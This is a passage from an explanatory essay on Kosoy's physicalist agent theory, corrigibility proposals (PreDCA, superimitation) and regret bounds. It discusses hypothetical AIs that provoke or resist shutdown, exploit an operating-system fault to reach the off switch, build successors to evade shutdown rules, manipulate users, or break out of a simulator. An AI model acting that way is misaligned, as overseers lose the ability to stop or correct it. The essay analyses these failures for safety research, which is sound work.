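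But it would also try to provoke the order, because 0.1 is better than the 0.2 it gets from the good ending. If the designers raised the figure to 0.5, it would provoke the order when its prospects were worse than 0.5 and try to prevent it when they were better. Soares and his colleagues found the same difficulty with the button.

Copies add a difficulty because the best-off copy alone determines the loss. An agent with a powerful computer could run G on an invented history, complete from its first step, in which the operator orders it to stop and it obeys. The world would then have realized that history, so with the figure at 0.1, the agent's loss would be at most 0.1 whatever the original copy did next. A Cartesian agent would gain nothing from this because its loss depends only on what it actually observes.

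The two theories also treat successors differently. In the Cartesian problem, copies and successors are part of the agent's environment, so designers have to specify separately how the agent should regard them. *Simplifying Corrigibility* proposes using "corrigibility" only for whether an AI itself resists shutdown or modification. It classifies a case where a corrigible AI builds an incorrigible one that does damage as a failure of safe exploration. It suggests changing the AI's whole utility function to favour low-impact, reversible outcomes, but acknowledges that nobody has a ready solution.

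Physicalism draws a definite line between an agent and its successors, which seems a real gain in clarity. Any machine that realizes G is the agent, wherever it is, while a successor with different outputs is something the agent has made. This distinction doesn't make either of them safe, and an agent could get around a rule about its own shutdown by building a slightly different program to carry on its work.

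### Kosoy's indirect route to corrigibility

Kosoy hopes to derive corrigibility from a more general guarantee. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes her approach in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, which includes her replies. Researchers first state an objective that an AI can do well on only if it is safe. They then prove a regret bound, a limit on how much worse the AI does than if it had known the truth from the start. If seizing the off switch leads to a bad score, an AI that satisfies the bound will rarely seize it. For example, if seizing the switch always lowers the score by 0.5 and the regret is at most 0.01, the AI will seize it with probability at most 2%.

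Byrnes found this suspiciously easy and wrote that it felt as if corrigibility "got magically pulled out of a hat". Kosoy answered with an analogy to cryptography, where a proof that a protocol is secure covers every attack possible within the model, so nobody has to list the attacks. Such proofs take a lot of work and still depend on unproven assumptions.

Byrnes also had a more specific doubt. If a certain kind of advanced AI does badly on its objective unless its designers add a feature to prevent some particular failure, then no regret bound can hold for that kind of AI in general, and any proof has to deal with the failure explicitly. Kosoy said she does think about such failures, to check that her models haven't assumed them away.

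Her analogy seems sound as a defence of the method, but the guarantee is only as good as the objective. A regret bound for the selfish loss of 2021 would make the agent more likely to resist shutdown, because resisting minimises that loss.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy describes her proposal, physicalist superimitation, as a protocol designed to learn the user's values reliably and act on them. She wants an AI that makes its own plans to protect humanity from unaligned AI. If it has learned the user's values correctly, it should stop when stopping serves those values, which may not always be when it is told to.

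A value learner can put off obeying even if it is uncertain about what the user wants. *cirl corrigibility is fragile* discusses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing exactly what it is. In one of its problem cases, a robot is told to switch off but does nothing until it has more information. That may be nearly as good as obeying, provided the robot really does nothing. But *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes corrigibility as a safety net for developing AIs that aren't yet perfectly aligned. Operators most need to be able to stop an AI when its values are slightly wrong, and such an AI could see no reason to stop.

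Kosoy has also proposed a safety condition, the Hippocratic principle, that doesn't require the AI to get the user's values exactly right. As Byrnes reports it, an AI shouldn't make things worse, by the user's own expectations, than if the user had carried on alone. In her example, the AI and the user share a keyboard. For the next hour, the AI can either leave the keyboard to the user or draw, say, five samples from its prediction of what the user would do and carry out the most promising one. If the user alone had a 1% chance of causing a disaster in that hour, the AI's chance is at most about 5%, assuming its predictions are accurate. The AI takes over only when it can show that the expected benefit outweighs this added risk.

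An AI limited in this way would probably leave its off switch alone, since a user is unlikely to spend the hour disabling it. But the guarantee covers only what the AI types. The AI might still reach the switch by exploiting a fault in the computer's operating system. Kosoy suggests preventing this with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it but is extremely slow. The protocol also assumes that the AI acts through one known channel, so it would have to be reworked for a physicalist agent, whose program may run in several places at once.

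## How could an AI identify its operator and infer what the operator wants?

To serve its user's values, an AI has to work out which part of the world is the user and what that user wants. A physicalist agent treats the user as one of the many programs the world runs, and the user's goal as whatever that program is unusually good at achieving.

### How good is a program at pursuing a goal?

Kosoy and Appel answer this by comparing a program with policies drawn at random. The comparison needs a loss function and a baseline, which is a probability distribution over policies. The agency score of a program G is

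g = −log₂ Pr(a policy drawn from the baseline has a loss no higher than that of G's own policy).

If one in 1,024 random policies does at least as well as G, the score is 10 bits. Each additional bit halves that share. The losses come from the fair counterfactual, which keeps G's code fixed and varies only what G does where the world runs it.

AIXI is the best possible Cartesian agent for its prior, but physicalism has no obvious counterpart. The score applies only to programs with source code, and it can't be infinite. Kosoy and Appel expect, but haven't proved, that programs can reach any finite score when the time horizon is infinite, because a program could obtain its own code and search for a near-optimal policy.

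### From behaviour to goals

The score measures how well a program serves a goal that someone has already specified. To infer an unknown goal, Kosoy tries every possible utility function U and asks how well the program serves it. (Her alignment proposals use utilities instead of losses, so higher is better.) A good fit isn't enough, because a table is perfect at being exactly the table it is. She therefore subtracts K(U), the length of U in bits. The probability that a program has the utility function U is proportional to

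2 to the power of (g − K(U)).

Suppose a utility function takes 40 bits to write down and gives the program an agency score of 100, for a net score of 60. A contrived function that rewards many small details of the program's behaviour might give an agency score of 120 but take 110 bits to write down, for a net score of 10. The difference of 50 bits makes the simpler function 2⁵⁰ (about a thousand trillion) times as likely.

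A program's highest net score over all utility functions also measures how agentic it is, because a program with a high net score for some utility function U is very good at something easy to state.

Suppose Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a large basket with 16 kinds of fruit and vegetables, four of them red. The baseline makes every sequence of picks equally likely. Four random picks are all red with probability 1/256, so "pick red things" has an agency score of 8. If the goal takes 5 bits to state, its net score is 3. "Pick exactly these four, in this order" has an agency score of 16, because only one sequence in 65,536 fits. But naming each of the four items takes 4 bits, so this goal takes at least 16 bits to state and its net score seems to be 0 at best.

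### The goal of acting exactly like yourself

A reader of a summary of Kosoy's proposal suspected that this method would infer that a person has the absurd goal "act exactly as this brain would". The reader assumed a uniform baseline, in which every sequence of actions is equally likely, and assumed that the person takes more actions than the number of bits needed to specify the brain.

With a uniform baseline, the goal "act exactly like this brain" can outscore the person's real goal. Suppose that a program for the brain takes 1,000 bits (a real one would take far more) and that the person makes 10,000 yes-or-no choices. Only one policy in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ matches all of those choices, so "act exactly like this brain" has an agency score of 10,000. Subtracting the roughly 1,000 bits needed to state it leaves a net score of about 9,000. Suppose the person's real goal takes 40 bits to state and has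 an agency score of 6,000, because many other sequences of choices would serve it equally well. Its net score is 5,960.

The problem is more general than the reader suggested. In the basket example, we can describe the exact list in 13 bits instead of 16, by using 5 bits to say that everything on it is red and 2 bits per item to say which of the four red kinds it is. That gives the list a net score of 3, the same as "pick red things". Any goal that narrows down the possible behaviour shortens the description of the actual behaviour by the same amount, so under a uniform baseline "do exactly this" always scores at least about as well as the real goal.

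A simplicity baseline, which makes short policies more likely, avoids this. Short programs can't score very high under it, so no goal can give the brain an agency score much above 1,000, however many choices the person makes. The goal "act exactly like this brain" takes about 1,000 bits to state, so its net score is about 0. If the policies that serve the real goal equally well have a total probability of 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, that goal has an agency score of 600 and a net score of 560. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy uses the same reasoning to show that the contrived function typically scores about 0 or less.

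The simplicity baseline also makes it harder to attribute a goal to someone. "Always pick apples" is a very short policy that achieves the goal of picking red things as well as Alice does, so her four picks are hardly any evidence that she has that goal. The method can detect only goals that take a complicated policy to achieve, so it probably works for human values but not for a person's simplest habits.

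### PreDCA

Kosoy presented her first alignment proposal based on physicalism in 2022. Its name, PreDCA, stands for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. An AI that follows it does five things:

1. It uses the bridge transform to find the programs that the world runs.
2. It selects the agents among them, which are the programs with a high net score for some utility function.
3. It looks for its own precursors. An agent is a precursor if it could have prevented the AI from existing by following a different policy.
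4. It classifies the precursors and discards those that are unlikely to be the user.
5. It infers the utility function that the user had before the AI existed, and chooses the policy that serves it best.

Observed behaviour doesn't determine a person's program, because infinitely many programs would have done the same things so far. These programs may differ in what they would do next or in situations that never arose. PreDCA chooses the program with the highest net score, so it favours the interpretation on which the person is most effective at pursuing a simple goal.

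The AI finds precursors by using counterfactuals about other agents' programs. Suppose Alice starts the AI by pressing a key. If her program had returned "don't press", nobody would have run the AI, so Alice is a precursor. Bob, who reads about the AI in a newspaper, is not a precursor. But Alice's manager and parents are also precursors, because her manager could have cancelled the project and her parents could have decided not to have children.

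Under the 2021 theory, saying that Alice could have "prevented" the AI from running can only mean that she could have made it uncertain whether the world runs it, because the original bridge transform never rules out that a program runs. The conservative transform of 2025 can express the stronger claim that the AI would not have run.

Classification has to remove the manager and the parents, as well as stranger candidates such as aliens. If the AI considers a hypothesis in which aliens are simulating it, the aliens are precursors, since they could have chosen not to run the simulation. An AI that mistook them for the user would serve their goals. PreDCA has a collection of possible filters for this step, such as a check against a model of human cognition, but no single rule. If several candidates remain, the AI combines their utility functions and gives more weight to the more likely ones.

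### Why the AI uses the user's earlier values

Suppose Alice values a wild garden at 1 and a paved yard at 0.2. An AI that maximises whatever she values at the end could pave the yard and then persuade her to love paving, which might be easier than growing a garden. An AI that follows PreDCA would rate this plan at only 0.2. It evaluates the result with the utility function Alice had before anyone switched it on, so it gains nothing by changing her mind. It also has no reward signal to tamper with, because it infers her values from its model of the world.

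This removes the incentive to make the user's values easier to satisfy, but not every reason to manipulate the user. If Alice might interfere with the garden by mistake, the AI could have a reason to deceive her to protect it, unless her earlier values count heavily against being deceived.

The argument also relies on the assumption that the AI can't influence the past, but a physicalist agent doesn't quite reason that way. In Newcomb's problem, it treats a prediction someone has already made as depending on its own choice. If Alice's earlier wishes depended on a forecast of what the AI would do, the AI's policy could affect them. This is probably a minor gap in practice, but a proof that the AI has no incentive to manipulate the user would have to address it.

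The AI still has to work out what Alice was like in the past from evidence that exists now, such as photographs and the things she has bought. One reader asked what would happen if someone destroyed that evidence or planted false evidence. Another party might do this, but the AI itself has nothing to gain from it, because its target is what Alice's program really was, not what the records show. A respondent said that tampering leaves traces and that an AI capable enough to be dangerous would reconstruct the past fairly accurately. The reader asked whether anyone could put a bound on how much information survives, and the respondent didn't have one.

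### Physicalist superimitation

The 2023 version of the proposal is physicalist superimitation, which Kosoy later renamed computational superimitation. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she defines a superimitator as an agent that receives another agent's policy and pursues that agent's goals significantly better than it does. Most research on inferring goals from behaviour aims only to match the original agent, or to outperform it only by making fewer random errors.

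Superimitation faces a dilemma. The AI can presumably infer a utility function exactly only from a perfect agent, whose behavior it couldn't improve on. It could improve on an imperfect agent, but errors in the inferred utility function might cancel the gain. The AI therefore needs some advantage over the person it imitates. Kosoy considers giving it more actions and observations than the person has, but finds this disappointing because the AI should also be better at thinking. She prefers to model the advantage as better hardware, which lets the AI run computations faster than the person can, or run some that the person can't run at all.

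She also revised the measure of agency. The new one is the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. For a policy π, it is the highest value, over all utility functions and priors, of

(length of the shortest policy that does at least as well as π) − (length of the utility function and prior together).

Suppose Alice's goal and prior together take 60 bits to describe, and the shortest policy that serves her goal as well as her own policy does takes 600 bits. This interpretation then gives her a score of 540. A policy's score can't be much higher than its own length, because the shortest policy that does as well can't be longer than the policy itself. Kosoy suggests reading the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

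ADAM uses the length of the shortest equally good policy, while the 2021 score uses the total probability of all equally good policies. Under a simplicity baseline, the shortest one alone has a probability of about 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, so the 2021 score can't be much higher than ADAM's. It could be lower if many slightly longer policies do as well. Kosoy doesn't know whether the two scores always roughly agree.

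ADAM's most important addition is inferring the person's beliefs as well as their goal. Suppose Alice takes a vitamin every day, either because she enjoys taking it or because she expects it to keep her healthy. An AI that learns the vitamin does nothing for her health should keep supplying it only if she enjoys taking it.

Beliefs and goals are partly interchangeable, because a loss of 10 with probability 0.2 and a loss of 4 with probability 0.5 both give an expected loss of 2. Kosoy suggests recovering only the product of probability and loss. This should be enough for an AI that starts from Alice's beliefs and updates them on better evidence, because the product determines the best action in each situation. It isn't enough for comparing Alice's losses with another person's.

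ADAM applies to a policy with known actions and observations, but it's unclear what these are for a person. Kosoy asks whether a human's inputs and outputs are light on the retina and muscle contractions, or electrical signals at the edge of the brain, and whether they include inner speech. An AI might also learn to refer to the sensors attached to someone's muscles when its designers meant the muscles. She hopes to avoid these choices by applying ADAM to the programs that the bridge transform finds, which would produce an agent detector that takes any hypothesis about the universe and returns the agents in it. She says she doesn't know how this would turn out for humans.

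Kosoy now uses causal links between agents to pick out the user. One agent influences another if its output affects what the other observes or whether the world runs the other. In her example, the AI starts up in a room with the user. The AI watches the user through a camera, and the user can read everything the AI prints on a terminal. Each quickly affects the other, and no other agent is in such a short loop with the AI during its early history. Alice's manager and parents would fail this test, even though they are precursors.

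The designers would have to make sure that the room contains no other agent and that they have set the right threshold for what counts as an agent. Kosoy warns of an AI version of *The Fly*, a film in which an insect gets into a scientist's machine and is merged with him.

In the full procedure, the AI goes through each hypothesis in its prior, finds the agents, picks out the user and infers the utility function the user had before the AI had any influence. If it finds no user or more than one, it discards the hypothesis. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, evaluating outcomes under each hypothesis by the utility function of that hypothesis's user.

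Suppose the AI gives a weight of 0.6 to hypothesis A and 0.4 to hypothesis B, which imply different users:

| Policy | Utility for the user in A | Utility for the user in B | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.64 |

The AI chooses policy 2, although policy 1 is better for the more likely user. Kosoy doubts this is the best way to combine preferences. She suggests adding a step in which the possible users bargain, each with their own beliefs. The AI would then choose the policy that maximises the product of their gains over policy 2.

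The rule about discarding hypotheses could make the AI reject the true hypothesis and act on the false ones that remain, for example if a colleague walks into the room and the procedure counts two users. Kosoy leaves open how to extend the procedure to groups. She speculates that designers might not need to, because the AI could arrange cooperation between everyone who was able to affect its creation.

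### Which parts are formal?

Kosoy describes physicalist superimitation as informal, and PreDCA was informal too. The table compares the two and shows how developed each part is.

| Task | PreDCA | Physicalist superimitation | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find running programs | Bridge transform | Bridge transform | Defined, with proofs |
| Measure agency | Total probability of policies that do as well | Shortest policy that does as well | Defined, with few known properties |
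| Infer the user's goal | Utility function with the best net score | Utility function and beliefs with the best net score | Formulas, but no proof that they find the right goal |
| Identify the user | Precursors and filters | Close causal loop | Sketch |
| Deal with several candidates | Weighted combination | Discard hypotheses with more than one user, then average or bargain over the rest | Sketch |
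| Compute the best policy | No algorithm | No algorithm | Left for later |

Kosoy left out the algorithm partly on purpose. Her procedure specifies what the AI should optimise, and she hopes that a practical algorithm could approximate this without checking every hypothesis. A commenter later hoped that she and Appel wouldn't decide on their own that they had solved alignment and build a superintelligence this way. Kosoy replied that she does hope to build one based on the procedure or a successor, but only once the theory is much more developed and researchers have thoroughly tested its assumptions.

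### Locking in the wrong values

Soto objects that PreDCA depends entirely on one mathematical account of what people want. If the account works, the AI won't impose a narrow set of present-day opinions, because the user presumably wants future generations to make many decisions for themselves. But he thinks the AI would still permanently affect the future. It would infer its goal from messy human behaviour, and he doubts that it could reliably separate values that nearly everyone shares from the quirks of a particular civilisation.

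The penalty for length keeps errors that follow no pattern out of the inferred utility function, because each would need its own description, but it doesn't keep out a systematic bias. Suppose the values Alice would endorse take 40 bits to state and have an agency score of 100, for a net score of 60. Without noticing it, she also gives people in distant countries a tenth of the weight she gives her neighbours. Adding this bias to the utility function takes 6 more bits, but the result fits her behaviour better and might have an agency score of 115. The net score would then be 69, so the AI would treat her bias as one of her values.

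According to Soto, Kosoy believes that some lock-in is inevitable and wants to find the best one. She is pessimistic about proposals that leave these decisions to future humanity. These views are a reason to prefer a well-founded method to a careless one, but they don't resolve the point about bias.

Alice might also want the AI to follow her later, more considered judgement. Her earlier utility function could include this wish, but that would give the AI a stake in what she later decides, so the function would also have to distinguish judgements she reaches freely from those the AI has induced.

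### A search that attackers can exploit

Soto's other main worry is that the AI has to consider a vast range of hypotheses to find the true one, and some will describe simulators who present themselves as the user. He doubts that a model of human cognition would filter these out, because attackers can resemble humans as closely as the AI's hypotheses allow. Also, the filter could check only how a candidate computes, not whether it has a human body. Since the AI's hypotheses determine what it does, he suggests that searching them safely may be as hard as the original problem of searching all possible programs for a safe AI.

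Kosoy's answer depends on her conjecture that physicalist agents who share a universe and most of their evidence come to agree. If an AI watches its user closely, simulators can't easily reproduce what it sees without simulating the user too. A user who is also a physicalist would then take the possibility of being in that simulation as seriously as the AI does.

The simulators might need only a crude copy of the user, one that the user wouldn't recognise as themselves. Kosoy doubts this, because the copy would have to be good enough to fool the AI. She says that the agent detector could be made to accept crude copies if necessary, but this might not help, because a detector that accepts worse copies of a person might also accept more impostors.

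A separate problem arises because a real AI couldn't examine every hypothesis and policy, so it would search using shortcuts. A reader pointed out that the search could then favour processes that are good at surviving it and have aims of their own. A respondent agreed that PreDCA doesn't rule this out, and said that its supporters hope a future theory of learning will. Another reader complained that the proposal had seemed to solve this problem but actually assumes a solution.

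That criticism seems fair. Kosoy claims in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that no other protocol has an explanation of how to prevent such hidden aims, but Kosoy's explanation concerns an AI that does what the specification requires. It assumes that the AI chooses the best policy for whatever it believes, which makes false hypotheses the main danger.

### People are not ideal agents

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that inferring a utility function from behaviour alone is essentially impossible, because an agent's goal could always be to do exactly what it does. Kosoy can answer this version of the argument with the simplicity baseline, but excluding one absurd goal doesn't ensure that the remaining evidence identifies a single sensible one.

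She conjectured that it would, at least for an ideal agent. Under the conjecture, if AIXI's policy were optimal for two utility functions, they would have to be locally equivalent, meaning that among sufficiently similar histories, one function would be the other multiplied by a positive number, with a constant added. A reader found a problem, and Kosoy agreed in the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the conjecture as stated is "obviously false". One can take any utility function and change it to 0, the lowest possible value, after an action the agent never takes. The agent still has no reason to take that action, so the same policy is optimal for both functions.

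Suppose Alice never moves abroad. Her behaviour might then fit both a utility function on which life abroad is pleasant but not quite as good as life at home, and another on which it is worthless. The penalty for length counts against the second function, which needs an extra clause. But an AI with far more power than Alice could bring about situations she would never reach, where the difference between the functions matters. Kosoy suggested possible repairs to the conjecture but hasn't proved a corrected version.

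Many people object that humans have no utility function, since psychologists have found that people often choose inconsistently. But the agency score can tolerate considerable imperfection. A chess player who loses to every grandmaster may still beat almost all short programs, so the best explanation of the player's moves is still that they want to win.

Kosoy replies that the objection undermines itself, because asking whether an AI is safe or good assumes that people have values, at least approximately. She compares these values to the sun's centre of mass. It has no exact location, because nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun, but astronomers can still use the concept. If people turn out to consist of several agents, or if their preferences change over time, she would extend the model, but only after researchers understand the simple case and can see that it fails.

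This is a good reason to keep using the idea of human values, but it doesn't show that the score identifies them. Astronomers can calculate the sun's centre of mass in different ways and get nearly the same answer, but nobody has shown that different reasonable measures of agency would give similar answers about what a person wants.

Kosoy also considered what kind of agent a person is. One option was to model the user as a physicalist, which would make it easier to apply the conjecture about agreement. But in 2023 the monotonicity principle still prevented a physicalist from preferring that a painful computation not run. Another was to model the user as a Cartesian agent and translate the user's goal into physicalist form for the AI, but the AI would then have ignored any such preference in the translation. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes this obstacle to both options.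 Her third idea was to build an AI that privileges the user's point of view, as a Cartesian agent privileges its own, but she had only a very early sketch of it.

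## What can be proved about such agents, and what does the learning-theoretic agenda still need?

Physicalist superimitation is one possible application of a broader research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda. Kosoy first described the agenda in 2018, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes its state as of 2023. The aim is a mathematical theory of intelligent agents precise enough to prove, under stated assumptions, whether a particular AI design is safe. The main tool is the regret bound, an upper limit on how much an agent loses by not knowing the truth from the start. Kosoy hopes to derive safety from such bounds, as she does with corrigibility. She thinks experiments alone can't provide the same confidence, because without a theory it is hard to tell whether their results will carry over to new domains, larger systems or different algorithms.

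The agenda starts from AIXI and tries to repair its defects one by one. Physicalism addresses the privileged position that AIXI gives itself in the universe, and offers one answer to what an agent can value. But nobody has proved a regret bound for a physicalist agent or settled how to define regret for one.

### Traps

An agent can learn by trial and error only if it can recover from its errors. Suppose it must go through one of two doors, and either door will lock behind it. In environment 1, the agent loses nothing behind the left door and 1 per step behind the right door. In environment 2, the losses are swapped. An agent that knew its environment would lose nothing, but one that doesn't will lose at least 0.5 per step on average in one of the two environments, whatever its policy and however long it runs.

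Kosoy calls an irreversible step like this a trap. No regret bound is possible for a set of hypotheses that includes both environments, and AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment. Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that there are no traps, but the real world has them. For example, an agent can fall off a cliff, or it can offend another agent that remembers the offense, which it may be unable to undo.

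The agent could instead choose the plan with the lowest expected loss under its prior. But when there are traps, approximating this plan is NP-hard even if the prior contains only a few small, deterministic environments, so there is probably no efficient method that always works. Kosoy also suggests starting from actions that the designers know to be safe and using them to discover others, but an agent with a rich prior could establish only approximately that a new action is safe.

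Running a program can also be a trap for a physicalist agent. If the program simulates a person in pain, the world has run that computation, and the agent cannot undo this later.

### Learning mathematics before acting

Kosoy has proposed a definition of learning for physicalist agents that doesn't require them to learn which theory of physics is true. The agent learns about mathematics, where experiments are usually harmless, and plans using a fixed prior about physics. It has three modules:

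- The Simulator is a computer that runs the programs the Learner asks for and reports their outputs.
- The Learner is the machine-learning algorithm. It chooses which programs to run and finally writes a program for the Controller.
- The Controller is a computer connected to the outside world. It runs the Learner's program, which chooses the agent's actions as observations arrive.

The Learner works with the Simulator during a training phase, without any observations from outside. The Controller then takes over.

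Suppose the agent has to get to the other side of a frozen lake. Its prior gives the ice a 0.7 probability of holding. Walking across has a loss of 0.1 if the ice holds and 0.9 if it breaks, for an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. Walking around the lake has a loss of 0.4. The agent can't safely test the ice by stepping on it, but it can estimate both expected losses by running simulations, because they are mathematical consequences of its prior. It will then walk across, and it may still fall through. The agent learns only how to act well according to its prior about physics, so a bad prior can still lead to disaster.

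The definition compares the agent with the best it could have done after the same amount of training. For training phases of every length up to N, it requires that

average loss ≤ average lowest possible loss + q · ε(N).

Here q is the probability that the agent exists, and ε(N) shrinks to zero as N grows. If a hypothesis gives the agent a 1% chance of existing, its average loss can exceed the lowest possible loss by at most 0.01 · ε(N). The agent therefore has to do well in the cases where it exists, and can't meet the requirement just by being unlikely to exist. The comparison treats each training length separately, so the agent doesn't have to account for traps that would affect it only after longer training.

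How fast ε(N) shrinks should depend on the complexity of the true hypothesis about mathematics and on the amount of computation needed to test it. The agent doesn't have to learn anything about programs that never halt.

The definition leaves out the side effects of the Simulator's experiments, including any suffering of simulated people, so that the agent can experiment freely. Kosoy defends this by comparing it to the usual criterion for a fair decision problem, under which only the agent's decisions matter, not how it reaches them.

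This gives up some of the protection for simulated minds that Ogren and Kosoy list as an advantage of physicalism. It also leaves out the risk that a program in the Simulator contains an agent that tries to break out. Kosoy argues that such an agent is unlikely to learn how to attack computers without outside observations, and that the definition does count the effects of whatever the Controller later runs. Her first argument seems weaker if the prior about physics is good, because detailed simulations of the world could reveal a lot about how computers work.

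The Learner may also need to make random choices. Suppose it estimates how often a program outputs 1 by always testing the same 100 inputs. In the worst case, the program outputs 0 on those inputs and 1 on all the others. If the Learner instead picks 100 inputs at random, and half of all inputs give 1, the probability that it gets only zeros is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But if the world runs enough copies of the agent, even very unlikely samples will occur somewhere. Kosoy's definition allows for this by treating a policy almost as favourably as any other policy that gives nearly the same probabilities.

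These agents don't always follow updateless decision theory. In a version of counterfactual mugging, the predictor uses an unknown digit of pi instead of a coin. Kosoy expects that an agent that plays repeatedly will stop paying if the same digit decides every round, but will keep paying if each round uses a new digit. She thinks this may resolve a conflict between learning and sticking to a policy chosen in advance. So far the proposal only defines success, and Kosoy doesn't prove that any algorithm achieves it.

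### Why there is no physicalist AIXI

AIXI is an ideal against which theorists can compare practical Cartesian agents. A physicalist counterpart would need source code that it could look for in the world, and AIXI has no such code.

Kosoy and Appel considered giving a program an extra table of data that lists the best policy. But the best policy depends on where the world runs the program, and the table is part of the program, so changing the table may change the best policy. There may therefore be no table that lists the best policy for the program that contains it.

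A program can avoid this circle by obtaining its own source code, searching for a policy whose loss is within 0.001 of the lowest possible, and following that policy. The code doesn't contain the result of the search, so it stays the same whatever the search finds. Replacing 0.001 with a smaller number should give a better agent, since fewer policies would perform as well as the one it follows.

This can raise the agency score without limit only if the time horizon is unlimited. With a finite horizon there are only finitely many policies, so the score has a maximum. For example, an agent with 32 possible policies, all equally likely under the baseline, can score at most 5 bits, because each policy has probability 1/32.

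The search is also far too slow to use. An agent that makes ten moves, with two possible actions and two possible observations each time, must choose an action for each of 349,525 histories. It therefore has 2^349,525 possible policies, a number with more than 100,000 digits.

More than one program can fit a description like "read your own code and find a good policy", so the theory may recommend different behaviour depending on which program the designers choose. Kosoy thinks this could be useful, because some of these programs may do well in decision problems where others do badly.

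### Regret bounds for Cartesian learners

Infra-Bayesian learning theory has made more progress for agents with a fixed boundary between themselves and the world. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) study a learner that repeatedly chooses an action, sees an outcome and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis assigns each action a set of probability distributions over outcomes. In each round, the environment can use any distribution in the set, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. One example is a household robot that can predict its own movements with definite probabilities but can describe the people around it only by a set of probabilities.

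Regret is the gap between the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees and the reward that the learner earns. Suppose the hypothesis is that lever A pays 1 at least 60% of the time and lever B pays 1 at least 30% of the time. The best guarantee is 0.6 a round, so a learner that earns 570 over 1,000 rounds has a regret of 30. Even if lever B actually pays 80% of the time, a learner that always pulls A has no regret under this hypothesis. But if the learner's hypotheses also include "lever B pays at least 80% of the time", which is also true, low regret requires earning close to 800.

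Appel and Kosoy's algorithm gets its predictions from a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that bets against any prediction that conflicts with the hypothesis, and the market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the predictions kept conflicting with a true hypothesis, its bettor's wealth would eventually exceed that total, which is impossible. Another bettor profits whenever the predictions are too optimistic about rewards. This keeps the total prediction error small even with many hypotheses. With 99% probability, a suitable measure of the error is at most about 12 for a thousand hypotheses and 19 for a million.

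The algorithm then chooses actions that either earn a good reward or help to tell the hypotheses apart. How well this can work depends on the decision-estimation coefficient, dec(ε). It is roughly the regret per round that the learner can't avoid while some hypotheses remain within a distance ε of its predictions. Over T rounds,

regret ≤ 2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T).

Here β limits the total prediction error, α limits the total over-optimism, and δ is the probability that these limits fail. If dec(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε, regret grows roughly as the square root of T, so a hundred times as many rounds reduces average regret per round by a factor of about ten. Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound. It doesn't match the upper bound, but together the two show which sets of hypotheses an agent can learn at a reasonable rate.

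The theorem gives regret bounds for two kinds of problem. In robust linear bandits, the learner chooses between options in each of T rounds, and each hypothesis is a point in a Z-dimensional space that puts linear constraints on the probabilities of outcomes. Kosoy's earlier bound for this problem grew as Z²√T, and the new one grows as Z√T, leaving out factors common to both. In the other problem, the learner plays T episodes of H steps each in a world with S states and A actions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is H√(S³AT), and the best earlier bound was H²(SAT²)^(1/3). One factor of H in the earlier bound is due to a weaker assumption about rewards. Without that factor, and with ten states and two actions, the new bound becomes smaller after about 20 million episodes.

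Kosoy's work on ambiguous online learning concerns prediction without actions, where the learner may predict several labels at once. A prediction is correct if it includes the actual label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. For instance, if the true hypothesis allows only rain or sun, "rain or snow" is a mistake even if it rains. Kosoy shows that, up to logarithmic factors, the best possible number of mistakes over N rounds stays constant, grows as √N or grows as N, depending on the set of hypotheses.

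These results support infra-Bayesianism as a theory of learning, but they avoid the problems that make physicalist regret difficult. The learner always knows which signals are its actions and which are its observations, its reward depends only on these, and nobody runs its code elsewhere. It can't fall into a permanent trap, because the guaranteed reward is available again in every round or episode. Kosoy and Appel suggested in 2021 that physicalist learning theory could begin with simple worlds in which the next physical state depends on the outputs of programs.

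### The missing prior

A physicalist agent also needs a prior over hypotheses about how physics depends on computations. Kosoy has sketched a prior in which each hypothesis is a program that decides whether, if y is the actual computational universe, another universe y′ is compatible with what physics encodes. The program can look up the outputs of computations in both universes, but it may reject y′ only if it finds a computation whose output differs between them.

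A program that looks up r and answers "no" if its outputs differ describes a world that runs r. A program that never looks anything up must always answer "yes", so it describes a world that encodes nothing about computations. Some of the program's inputs can be random and others can have Knightian uncertainty. Shorter programs would get more weight, as in the Solomonoff prior. This seems a natural way to describe a world by the computations it depends on, but it shares the Solomonoff prior's main drawback, which is that some programs take an enormous amount of time or never finish.

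*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* therefore calls for a "frugal" prior that favours simple hypotheses, can describe the real world and still allows an agent to find good policies in a reasonable time. Existing efficient methods mostly work for worlds with a small number of states. A world of 100 objects with ten possible states each has 10¹⁰⁰ states, so the prior needs a language that can describe such a world by its parts. Kosoy lists several candidates, all unfinished. She also finds it plausible that deep learning systems such as transformers already learn with a prior of this kind. She gives lower priority to that line of research because many academics are working on it and a breakthrough could make AI systems more capable.

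Even a good prior wouldn't make the calculations practical. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could have regret that grows as √T in the episodic problem. A physicalist agent would also have to apply the bridge transform, and nobody has worked out how much computation that takes in general. The published theory also mostly assumes finitely many programs. Kosoy has found that an infinite version needs extra mathematical structure to track which outputs depend on which others.

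### Which bridge transform?

Ogren and Kosoy also want an axiomatic characterization of the bridge transform, meaning a list of properties that only one transform has. Such a list could confirm one of the two existing definitions or lead to a better one.

The definitions imply that some attractive properties can't all be on the list. Suppose the world is a blank screen and a program r outputs 0 or 1. We might want the following:

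- If the agent knows nothing about r, the only possible α is {0, 1}, so r is unrealized.
- Adopting a more specific hypothesis never adds a possibility.
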